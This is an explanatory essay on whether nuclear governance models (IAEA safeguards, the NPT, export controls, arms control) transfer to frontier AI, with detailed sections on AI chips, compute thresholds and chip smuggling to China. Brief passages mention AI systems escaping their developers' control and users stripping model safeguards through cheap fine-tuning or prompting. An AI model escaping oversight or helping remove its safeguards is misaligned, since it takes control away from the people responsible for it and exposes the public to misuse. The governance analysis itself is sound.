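# Whether nuclear non-proliferation governance models transfer to advanced AI

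## How nuclear weapons are controlled, and why AI is compared with them

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to prevent more states or groups from acquiring nuclear weapons. Since the 1950s governments have pursued it through an inspection agency, a treaty and export controls. The United States and Russia have also agreed at times to limit the weapons they already own. Since 2023 several heads of AI companies, the Secretary-General of the United Nations and many researchers have proposed governing the most advanced AI in a similar way. This is usually called an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit civil nuclear sites. Specialists in nuclear policy replied within weeks that the two technologies differ too much.

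That dispute is hard to judge without knowing which part of the nuclear system a speaker means, because the parts do different jobs and bind different countries.

### The parts of the nuclear system

Civil and military nuclear technology overlap. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power-station fuel can enrich it further for a bomb, and an ordinary uranium-fuelled reactor makes plutonium as it runs. A government can therefore come fairly close to building a weapon through work that looks normal for an energy programme.

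The IAEA dates from 1957. Its Statute gives it two tasks that are somewhat in tension: to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not serve any military purpose. Safeguards grew out of the second task. They are the system of declarations, measurements and inspections that checks whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. At first their reach was limited, because the Statute authorises them only for materials, equipment and information that the agency itself supplies or supervises, unless states ask for them elsewhere.

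The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made safeguards mandatory for most of its members. Five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep nuclear weapons for the time being. The others promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their civil nuclear material. In return, they get access to civil technology and a promise by the five to negotiate towards disarmament. The IAEA, which carries out the inspections, was founded thirteen years before the treaty took effect, which offers some precedent for setting up an AI agency before a treaty exists. The IAEA has no power to punish states. When its board finds a state in breach, it reports the matter to the UN Security Council, and governments decide what to do next.

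Export controls cover the trade in equipment. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on lists of materials and machinery and on the conditions for selling them, including safeguards. The group is based on an understanding among sellers rather than a treaty. It works to the extent that few countries make the goods and those countries act together.

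Washington and Moscow separately agreed limits on their own arsenals, in which the IAEA has no role. From the first strategic arms agreements of 1972 to the New START treaty of 2010, the two governments capped missiles, bombers and, later, warheads. They checked each other's compliance by satellite and, from the late 1980s, by inspecting each other's bases. New START expired in February 2026.

### Four aims that share a name

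People who recommend "the nuclear model" for AI may mean any of four things.

| Aim | Nuclear example | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation: keep newcomers out | The NPT pledge, IAEA safeguards, export controls | Denying advanced chips or the most capable models to states and groups that lack them |
| Arms control: limit what rivals have or are building | US–Russian ceilings on missiles and warheads | A ceiling, agreed between the United States and China, on how powerful a system either may train |
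| Disarmament: give the weapons up | South Africa's dismantling of its six bombs around 1990 | Deleting existing models above some level of capability |
| Safety regulation: prevent accidents in lawful use | National licensing of power plants | Testing and licensing a model before its developer may release it |

The fourth differs from the others because a safety regulator assumes that the technology is legal and will spread. National authorities do most of the safety regulation of nuclear power. The IAEA contributes standards, which a fact sheet by International Information Programs, a US government information service, lists as a separate function from safeguards. Safeguards do not prevent accidents. Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down in 2011 even though Japan kept the plant's fuel under full IAEA safeguards.

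Which aim suits AI depends on which danger one wants to prevent. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, an interview with Perrigo (2025), Hassabis described two worries. The first was that "bad actors", from individuals to rogue nations, would use the technology for harm, and the second was that highly capable systems would escape their developers' control. Nonproliferation addresses the first worry but does little about the second, because the developers most likely to build such a system are those already in the lead, and keeping newcomers out does not restrain them. Preventing a loss of control requires safety regulation or an agreement among the leading developers to slow down.

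IAEA safeguards apply in full to states that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the five recognised weapon states open only the civil facilities they choose. An "IAEA for AI" that copied this arrangement would inspect nearly every country except those that build the most powerful models, although most people who use the phrase want inspections to focus on those countries.

### How a frontier model is made

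A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability at a given time. To make one, a company installs tens of thousands of specialised chips in a data centre and connects them so that they can work on a single calculation. The model starts as a very long list of numbers, set more or less at random, which together turn an input into a prediction, such as the next word of a sentence. Engineers feed it an enormous quantity of text and other data in batches, and after each batch the software adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. This process, called the training run, lasts for weeks or months, and the finished list of numbers is the model's weights. The developer then trains the model further in shorter rounds, rewarding it for giving useful answers, completing tasks, and refusing certain requests.

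All this is measured in compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak, and engineers might get 40% of that in a long training run. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take one chip roughly 8,000 years. Thirty thousand chips would finish in a little over three months while drawing around 40 megawatts, as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes.

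Companies spend this much because it has worked. In a panel discussion transcribed by the newsletter A Letter a Day, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the link between a model's compute and its cognitive ability "exponential" and said that revenue had risen with ability, from about $100 million in 2023 to $10 billion in 2025. The expense also keeps the field small. Perrigo wrote in 2025 that only a few technology giants had the computing infrastructure for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

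Running a finished model can take far fewer chips than training it. If the model's weights are a trillion numbers of one byte each, they fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive or in the combined memory of sixteen of the chips just described. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies as a workforce, still takes a data centre. But anyone with the weights and a modest number of chips can run the model and train it further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Hassabis told Perrigo that once a model is open in this way, "the whole world can use it for anything".

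A control measure (a binding limit on building, holding or using AI) could therefore apply at several points. Governments could restrict chip sales, limit the size of training runs, require developers to guard the weights, or regulate how people run and release the finished model. Limits on chips and training runs resemble nuclear controls far more than the other two do, because they involve large physical facilities. After training, the dangerous object is a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original.

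### Where the proposal came from

The phrase entered public debate with OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published on 22 May 2023. By superintelligence they meant systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build them. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, restrict deployment and set security requirements. Projects well below the threshold would need no licences or audits. They thought that tracking compute and energy use gave some hope that this was practicable. Companies could begin voluntarily, individual countries could follow, and the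 agency would come later.

Little of this describes the IAEA. A safety regulator can demand audits and restrict deployment, but the IAEA has no such authority over a power station. The founders also suggested that the leading developers might agree, with the new agency's backing, to cap the yearly growth of AI capability, which would be arms control. OpenAI mainly borrowed the idea of international inspection from the nuclear case. The founders did not propose a ban. They argued that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even that might not work, because superintelligence becomes cheaper to build each year and more developers are trying to build it. These trends are also a problem for the inspection plan, since cheaper and more numerous projects are harder to inspect.

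António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea three weeks later. He said he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). At the Security Council that July, he welcomed calls for a new body modelled on the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to the UN's account of the meeting. Those three have little in common. The IAEA carries out inspections, the ICAO sets technical standards for aviation, and the IPCC assesses published science. Guterres went on to describe a body that would gather expertise and support joint research, with no mention of inspections.

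In October 2023 Hassabis told the Guardian, in remarks that OODA Loop reproduced, that governments should start with something like the IPCC, then build an international research centre for AI safety like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and "maybe" one day an equivalent of the IAEA that "actually audits these things". Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023) quotes the same interview, in which he said he did not think any existing model was "directly applicable".

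### The first replies

Ian Stewart, a nonproliferation specialist, answered OpenAI within three weeks in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023). He accepted that one might argue that both AI and nuclear weapons could destroy the world, but objected that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI would do so, whereas everyone understood how nuclear weapons would. On his reading, states built nuclear safeguards only because they agreed on the threat, so states have to agree on what a danger is before they act collectively.

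Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, went further in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). Their main argument was technical. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special materials, which leave traces so distinctive that inspectors can find minute amounts. AI is general-purpose software that developers increasingly design for mass use, so there is nothing comparable to lock up or measure. Afina and Lewis also held that there was no "hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI, and that talk of one drew attention away from harms already under way. They preferred drug regulation as a model for releasing AI products, and the IPCC as a model for an international body.

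The two arguments have not held up equally well. The one about materials is as strong as it was, but it had a visible gap even then. Afina and Lewis granted that training AI "can require heavy investment and supercomputers", and supercomputers are physical, expensive and hard to hide. Those who favour controls on compute start from that concession. Such controls may not be enough, because the finished weights are easy to move. The answer depends on the specifics of chips and data centres, and the general contrast between software and physical materials does not settle it.

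The argument about evidence depended on when it was made, and governments have acted since. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis told Axios that the hacking abilities of current systems were "warning shots", and that within 18 months those abilities, and graver biological and nuclear threats, could be present in open models that no government controls. None of this amounts to the consensus among states that Stewart described, since the US acted alone against a company under its own jurisdiction and did not need a rival government to agree on the danger.

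### What has become of the idea

In February 2026, at the AI summit in Delhi, Altman still said the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate on AI and respond quickly as circumstances change, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*. Other heads of AI companies have looked to domestic regulators as models. Axios describes a plan Hassabis published in July 2026 that is based on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Once the tests had been shown to work, models from any country would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The new body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Amodei prefers a public agency like the one that regulates American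 aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. Both plans would regulate safety under US authority and would not need a treaty.

Internationally, the comparison comes mostly from people who have worked in or near the United Nations. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the agency that inspects for chemical weapons, cited nuclear weapons as a precedent in September 2026 (Robinson and Üzümcü, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026). That same month, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI to be regulated along the lines of nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). In November, the current secretary-general, Guterres, asked governments to agree by next year on a multilateral framework with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent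 oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

The countries whose consent would matter most want different things. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the United States opposes formal global structures for governing AI, though it may support voluntary cooperation. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries, rather than one led by the United States. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy says he thinks an AI counterpart of the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

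### Five conditions

AI is like nuclear weapons in some ways and unlike them in others, so it is more useful to ask which conditions nuclear control has depended on, and whether AI meets them or offers substitutes. Most of the arguments concern five conditions. None of them held perfectly for nuclear weapons, so if AI meets one only partly, that does not by itself settle whether the nuclear models transfer. Some proposals need only some of the five. A national licensing scheme does not need a rival's consent, and a treaty between two powers does not need a bargain with other countries.

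1. There is an input that governments can control. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and few countries can make either. For AI the leading candidate is the advanced chip.
2. Outsiders can check compliance. They have to be able to tell a forbidden activity from a permitted one, early enough to respond, and without learning so many secrets that the inspected party refuses to let them in.
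3. Rival powers want restraint, each judging that a limit on both sides is better than none. Stewart's point about agreeing on the threat belongs here.
4. Countries outside the leading group accept the bargain. The NPT offered them civil nuclear technology. ITPro raised the same problem for the Hassabis plan: it was unclear why foreign companies would submit to American approval, and the only inducement on offer was access to the American market.
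5. Someone enforces the rules. Inspectors can report a violation, but other governments have to be willing to make it costly, including when the violator is powerful or a friend.

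## What it means for a governance model to transfer

Political scientists who study how governments borrow from one another define "transfer" broadly. Stone (2003), in *Transnational Transfer Agents and Global Networks in the ‘Internationalisation’ of Policy*, adopts David Dolowitz and David Marsh's definition of policy transfer as the use of knowledge about policies, institutions or ideas in one political setting, past or present, to develop them in another. Governments can transfer whole institutions, attitudes or "negative lessons", and the degree of transfer ranges from straightforward copying to loose inspiration. A government that studied the IAEA closely and then built something quite different might still have transferred a good deal.

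People who argue about an "IAEA for AI" usually consider only whether to copy the IAEA. Nuclear history has other uses, and objections to copying may not apply to them.

### Four kinds of transfer

Copying an institution means setting up an AI agency or treaty with the same structure as a nuclear one. The familiar example is an "IAEA for AI". Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, described in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), would copy the whole nuclear bargain, including the reward for joining. It is modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of 1953. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together withhold essential inputs from states that stayed out.

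A more modest kind of transfer borrows a single function. A permissive action link, for example, is a coded lock that stops anyone without authorisation from arming a nuclear weapon. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) recounts that the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union, and quotes Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants an AI equivalent because it is "a safety technology that you would want your competitors to use". Staff vetting could also transfer. The United States screens the people who work with its nuclear weapons, and Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment recommends applying the same principle to people who run AI in sensitive settings (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). A government could adopt either measure without an international agency.

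Borrowing a concept means using the ideas of nuclear strategists to think about AI. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power holds back from trying to build superintelligence because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, suggests a gentler Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation, in which one power takes a first step towards restraint without being asked and keeps pressing the others to match it. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to go first, partly because it is behind in the AI race and would gain from slowing it.

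AI governance can learn from nuclear control even where it failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control the raw materials for bombs and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that rivals will not consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. Toby Ord drew a different lesson from the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first bombs. Because Soviet spies got through its security, he warns AI developers against relying on secrecy to give them time for safety research just before the breakthrough. They should expect competitors to be close behind.

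An American president can still order a nuclear launch alone. Gibbons (2026) warns in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* of a similar concentration of power in the few company heads who decide when to release an AI model that others could misuse on a large scale.

### What Hatz found in 43 works

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, collected 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles, preprints and policy reports in English, and followed up the reference lists of those she selected. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear technology, history, strategy or institutions. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation for AI, or proposed only extending existing law to particular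 military uses.

The studies fall into four problem areas. The first covers the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control. The second covers security and strategy between rival powers, the third covers international institutions and agreements, and the fourth covers domestic safety regulation.

Most of the works on institutions that discuss the IAEA stress its limits as a model, while the works on domestic regulation, which look at nuclear power licensing, accident reporting and liability law, are "quite optimistic". Their optimism is unsurprising, since a national regulator doesn't need a rare material or a rival's consent. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) also puts domestic governance first, as the harder and more urgent task.

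Her central finding is that the analogy has several uses that do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Scholars draw concepts and cautionary lessons from it, and they cite it as a precedent that makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. For example, Niels Bohr asked Churchill and Roosevelt to put atomic energy under international control, so a proposal for an international monopoly on AI chips has some precedent.

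The finding is sound but weaker than it may look. Hatz doesn't count how many works use the analogy in each way, and her selection rules favoured people who already thought nuclear history worth studying. She also counts it as a useful lesson when a scholar discovers that a nuclear policy would not work for AI, so no difference between the technologies, however large, could make the comparison worthless. But she accepts that applying a nuclear policy directly requires close similarity, and most critics attack direct application, so she and they disagree less than her framing suggests.

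### The argument from difference

The critics' reasoning usually has this shape:

1. Nuclear control worked because nuclear technology has certain features, such as dependence on a rare material.
2. AI lacks those features.
3. Nothing else about AI could do the same job.
4. So the nuclear model will fail for AI.

Critics seldom state the third premise, but their conclusion depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share a further one. This support generally comes in degrees. Pointing out a difference usefully weakens it, but does not by itself show that the borrowed institution would fail.

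The first premise is uncertain, because nuclear control worked only partly and historians disagree about why. In its early years the NPT was "more signal than barrier", according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed outside it. Panda lists inspections, treaties and the US-led alliance network among the things that have made the bomb easier to live with. If an American security guarantee persuaded an ally that it did not need a bomb, the scarcity of uranium had little to do with that decision. Historians cannot test how much any one cause mattered by rerunning the period without it.

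The second and third premises depend largely on what counts as lacking a feature. In *Analogy* (2025), the psychologist Gentner defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. For the purpose of control, then, chips can be analogous to enriched uranium without physically resembling it, provided they are necessary for frontier models, as enriched uranium is for bombs, and similarly available from few suppliers. The same test counts against some enthusiasts for the analogy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) locates the resemblance between AI and nuclear technology in their consequences, not their physics. Similar consequences would give governments a similar reason to want control, but would not give them the means to achieve it.

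The differences between AI and nuclear technology are a strong argument against copying nuclear institutions, because an institution's parts depend on one another and one missing feature can disable the rest. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists gathered more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks to discuss AI and nuclear risk. The participants found the analogy "informative and incomplete", and did not think a "one-step institutional transplant" was realistic. They preferred to start with narrower agreements and shared norms. Stone gives a general reason for that order, which is that people in a new setting will accept borrowed structures only once matching norms are in place.

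Whether a governance model transfers has to be judged one function at a time. Nuclear material accounting requires a material that inspectors can measure, while a coded lock doesn't need one. Export controls fall in between. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that such controls have historically worked far worse for software and data than for physical goods. This is evidence against trying to stop the export of model weights, but not against controls on chips.

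A concept borrowed from nuclear strategy fails for AI only if its assumptions don't hold there. Mutual assured AI malfunction assumes that each power knows roughly how advanced the others' AI is. Iskander Rehman's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute, gives reason to doubt this. In 1949, American and British aircraft caught radioactive traces of the first Soviet test on paper filters, and even then some officials in Washington refused to believe the result. Rehman expects no comparable way to detect the first superintelligence. He still recommends using deterrence theory, with care, because strategic studies has no other body of work as rich on mutual vulnerability or escalation.

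The argument that nuclear governance models don't transfer because AI is software applies least to lessons from failure. The Baruch Plan failed for political reasons, and AI being software does not make a rival more willing to surrender its chance of catching up.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the fullest case that the nuclear model does not transfer because AI differs from nuclear technology. It cites three differences. One is that AI has no input that governments can withhold, and whether this is true depends on facts about chips. The other two concern what kind of technology AI is.

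Critics of the nuclear comparison first argue that AI has a much wider range of uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of fission in world politics is the bomb. AI, like electricity, has uses across the economy, and these critics say it is not a weapon at all. It may help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but so would training more physicists, and no government regulates physics doctorates as weapons.

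Fission is dual-use too, but Klyman and Piliero argue that governments can separate its civil and military uses, but not those of AI. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so governments can permit the first and forbid the other two. In AI, the same system that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. This is a better objection than generality alone, though the nuclear line is less natural than their argument suggests. France separates plutonium commercially to make new reactor fuel. Governments had to decide which civil activities were too close to a bomb, and they have never fully agreed.

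The nuclear line was workable because a country could get most of the benefit without the dangerous part by buying its fuel from abroad. A developer that keeps its weights and sells access over the internet offers something similar, since customers can use the model without holding a copy. This arrangement is less secure than a fuel contract, because a customer may prompt the model into giving dangerous help or, where the developer also sells fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data), use that to remove the safeguards. Klyman and Piliero describe removing them this way as easy and inexpensive, and point out that many models one generation behind the leaders are free to download.

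The other reply is that a limit need not cover AI in general. OpenAI's founders exempted everything well below a threshold, and a rule for the few largest training runs would not affect software that sorts invoices. Horowitz and Kahn answer that if open models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling the frontier will not control the uses that matter. They are probably right about fraud and ordinary military logistics. But a frontier limit would do some good against a danger that appears only in the most capable systems, at least until other developers reached the same level.

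### Value that rises by degrees

The remaining difference Horowitz and Kahn identify is in strategic value. With nuclear weapons, they write, "you either have them or you don't", and even an old, crude bomb changes a country's position in the world. The value of AI, like that of aircraft carriers or engines, depends on how good it is. This matters for control because governments can forbid crossing a sharp threshold, but if every model is slightly better than the last, no single step looks like a violation.

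They cite the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 on Iran's enrichment sites as evidence of how much the bomb matters, but the example complicates their point because Iran did not have one. The two governments acted on how close they thought Iran was to a bomb, which is a matter of degree. Asterisk describes similar degrees of closeness in earlier decades, when states kept adding to their nuclear capabilities without weaponising them. Everyone could measure that closeness against a known end point, but AI has no agreed equivalent.

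The objection also applies mainly to nonproliferation, which separates states that have nuclear weapons from states that don't. American and Soviet (later Russian) negotiators represented states that already had them, and they set ceilings that could have been higher or lower, such as New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Rivals can cap something that increases by degrees if they agree on how to count it.

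States may not want to accept a ceiling on AI capability. Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and one of the differences is that AI "has advantages that don't plateau". Once each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, further warheads added little, so accepting a ceiling meant giving up little. If a more capable model always brings more wealth and military power, states that accept a ceiling on capability forgo some of both every year. This seems a more serious difficulty for arms control than the lack of a sharp threshold.

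Superintelligence might be a threshold comparable to the nuclear one. Horowitz and Kahn concede that it could give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Rehman takes the possibility seriously, including a system that could override an enemy's cyber defences and disable its military command. But Rehman also notes that broad technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through economies. Panda thinks AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment".

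A sharp jump would strengthen the motive for an agreement, but it would help the case for nuclear-style control less than its advocates may hope. If no one can predict where the threshold lies, governments would have to set the limit well short of it, using a proxy such as compute. If the advantage went to whoever crossed it first, the urgent task would be arms control among the leaders rather than nonproliferation.

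### If high voltage could destroy a city

Suppose electricity were just as it is now, except that any circuit above ten million volts could destroy a city and nobody had any other use for such a voltage. (The highest-voltage transmission lines today run at about 1.1 million volts.) Electricity would still be a general-purpose technology, and its value would still rise gradually below that threshold, but it would be absurd for governments to leave circuits above the threshold unregulated for those reasons.

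Suppose electricity were dangerous only above ten million volts. Some nuclear institutions would help to control it. States could pledge to stay below that limit, as NPT members pledge not to build bombs, and they would give up almost nothing by doing so. If reaching the limit took a transformer hall that only three companies could build, their governments could agree on conditions of sale, and inspectors could visit the halls without monitoring ordinary uses of electricity. Inspectors would have no hope of measuring the electricity itself, as they measure uranium. The NPT's offer of civil technology would also fail, because countries would not give anything up for a technology they already had. If a hobbyist could reach the limit with household parts, neither the pledge nor the inspectors would be much use. Control would be awkward because electricity has so many uses, but it would be possible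 only if the equipment were scarce.

AI is closer to a harder version of this case, in which engineers believe the line exists but place it anywhere between two and fifty million volts, better wiring lowers it a little each year, and the most profitable factories want to run near the top of the range. A cautious limit of two million volts would forbid much harmless and valuable work, and the countries that wanted to do that work would dispute the number. Pledges, supplier agreements and inspections would still be useful, but someone would first have to find the line and then keep revising it. Panda describes the corresponding problem with compute. The IAEA can work out mostly from physics what counts as a "significant quantity" of uranium or plutonium, which is roughly the amount needed for a bomb, but the compute needed for a dangerous AI system also depends on the data, the training methods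 and the design.

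## The input that can be controlled: uranium and plutonium against AI chips

The IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb once they have 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It calls these amounts "significant quantities". They allow for losses in processing (the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium), and some physicists think they are too high because a skilled designer can make a bomb with less. But even after eighty years of better engineering, a bomb still takes kilograms rather than grams. Inspectors therefore know how much missing material should alarm them, and that amount will still be about right in ten years.

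Excludability is how far governments can deny something to those who want it. In nuclear technology, the scarce input is a manufactured product, as it is with AI chips. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers, are slightly off when they say that nuclear technology is excludable because it depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. Uranium ore is fairly common, and more than a dozen countries have mined it. But only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and a country has to concentrate it by spinning uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges that exploit a difference in mass of about 1%. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a reactor has to make it, and then a chemical plant has to extract it from fuel so radioactive that workers handle it by remote control.

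Nuclear controls never kept everyone out either. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* notes that President Truman expected the Soviet Union to need decades to build a bomb, and that China built one despite export controls. It would be unfair to expect chip controls to keep everyone out when uranium controls did not.

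### How chips compare

A few companies dominate the advanced AI chip industry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the bottlenecks. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and two or three companies dominate that market. More than a dozen countries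 have learned to enrich uranium, but none yet makes a leading AI chip entirely at home.

AI chips are also bulky in the amounts that matter. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium takes up little more than a litre. Thirty thousand AI chips, housed eight to a server weighing about 130 kilograms, weigh nearly 500 tonnes with their servers and need as much power as a town. Scher and colleagues consider a data centre of 100,000 chips hard to hide and think intelligence services could probably find one of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A single chip gives off no radiation and looks much like other electronics, so detection depends on finding the cluster.

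AI chips are also easier to control because they need replacing sooner. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a government that illicitly acquires enough for a bomb has it for good. AI chips are typically in service for only a few years, so a country that relies on smuggled chips has to keep smuggling them, and a cut in supply starts to limit it within one product cycle.

The number of AI chips and the demand for them make them harder to control than uranium or plutonium. Scher and colleagues cite a count of about 3.8 million data-centre processors shipped by Nvidia in 2023. Apart from weapons programmes, only naval reactors and a few research reactors and isotope producers have much use for highly enriched uranium, so an unexplained order is suspicious in itself. Almost any large business has a plausible reason to buy AI chips, so smugglers can hide their purchases among lawful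 ones. The same demand gives engineers everywhere a reason to make substitutes. Horowitz and Kahn regard this incentive as a general weakness of export controls, and it is much worse for a product with a huge civil market.

### Export controls and smuggling

In October 2022 the US government banned the export to China of high-end AI chips and the equipment for making the most advanced ones. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan cooperated, according to CyberScoop. This was the start of something like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the US has since both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of equal or lesser power (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

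In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its export controls on AI chips again. Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips had been renting time on them in other countries. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to a foreign data centre that supplies significant amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials judged the risk of diversion to be unusually high in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so chips bound for those countries also need a licence unless the buyer belongs to an American company. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Johnson reports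 in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that data centres and sellers with deals under way have 90 days to get licences.

Smuggling is the main evidence that it is hard to deny others access to chips. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He added in his written testimony that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The senators were particularly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly ending up in China. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

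The largest recent estimate, *No Red Flags* from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts of power draw. Part of the evidence is a gap in trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, and China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. The gap shows rerouting, but the customs category also covers ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. SemiAnalysis infers that many are AI servers because those from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each. This evidence is suggestive and fits what Huang told the Senate, but the 1.5-gigawatt estimate also rests on private data that the firm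 sells to subscribers.

If the estimate is roughly right, the leak is very large. At about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.1 million chips of the 2023 generation, or more than 35 clusters of 30,000. The chips are probably scattered among many owners, and a developer would have to gather and connect them to use them for one training run. Still, a nuclear supplier that lost track of more than 35 significant quantities would consider the control system to have failed.

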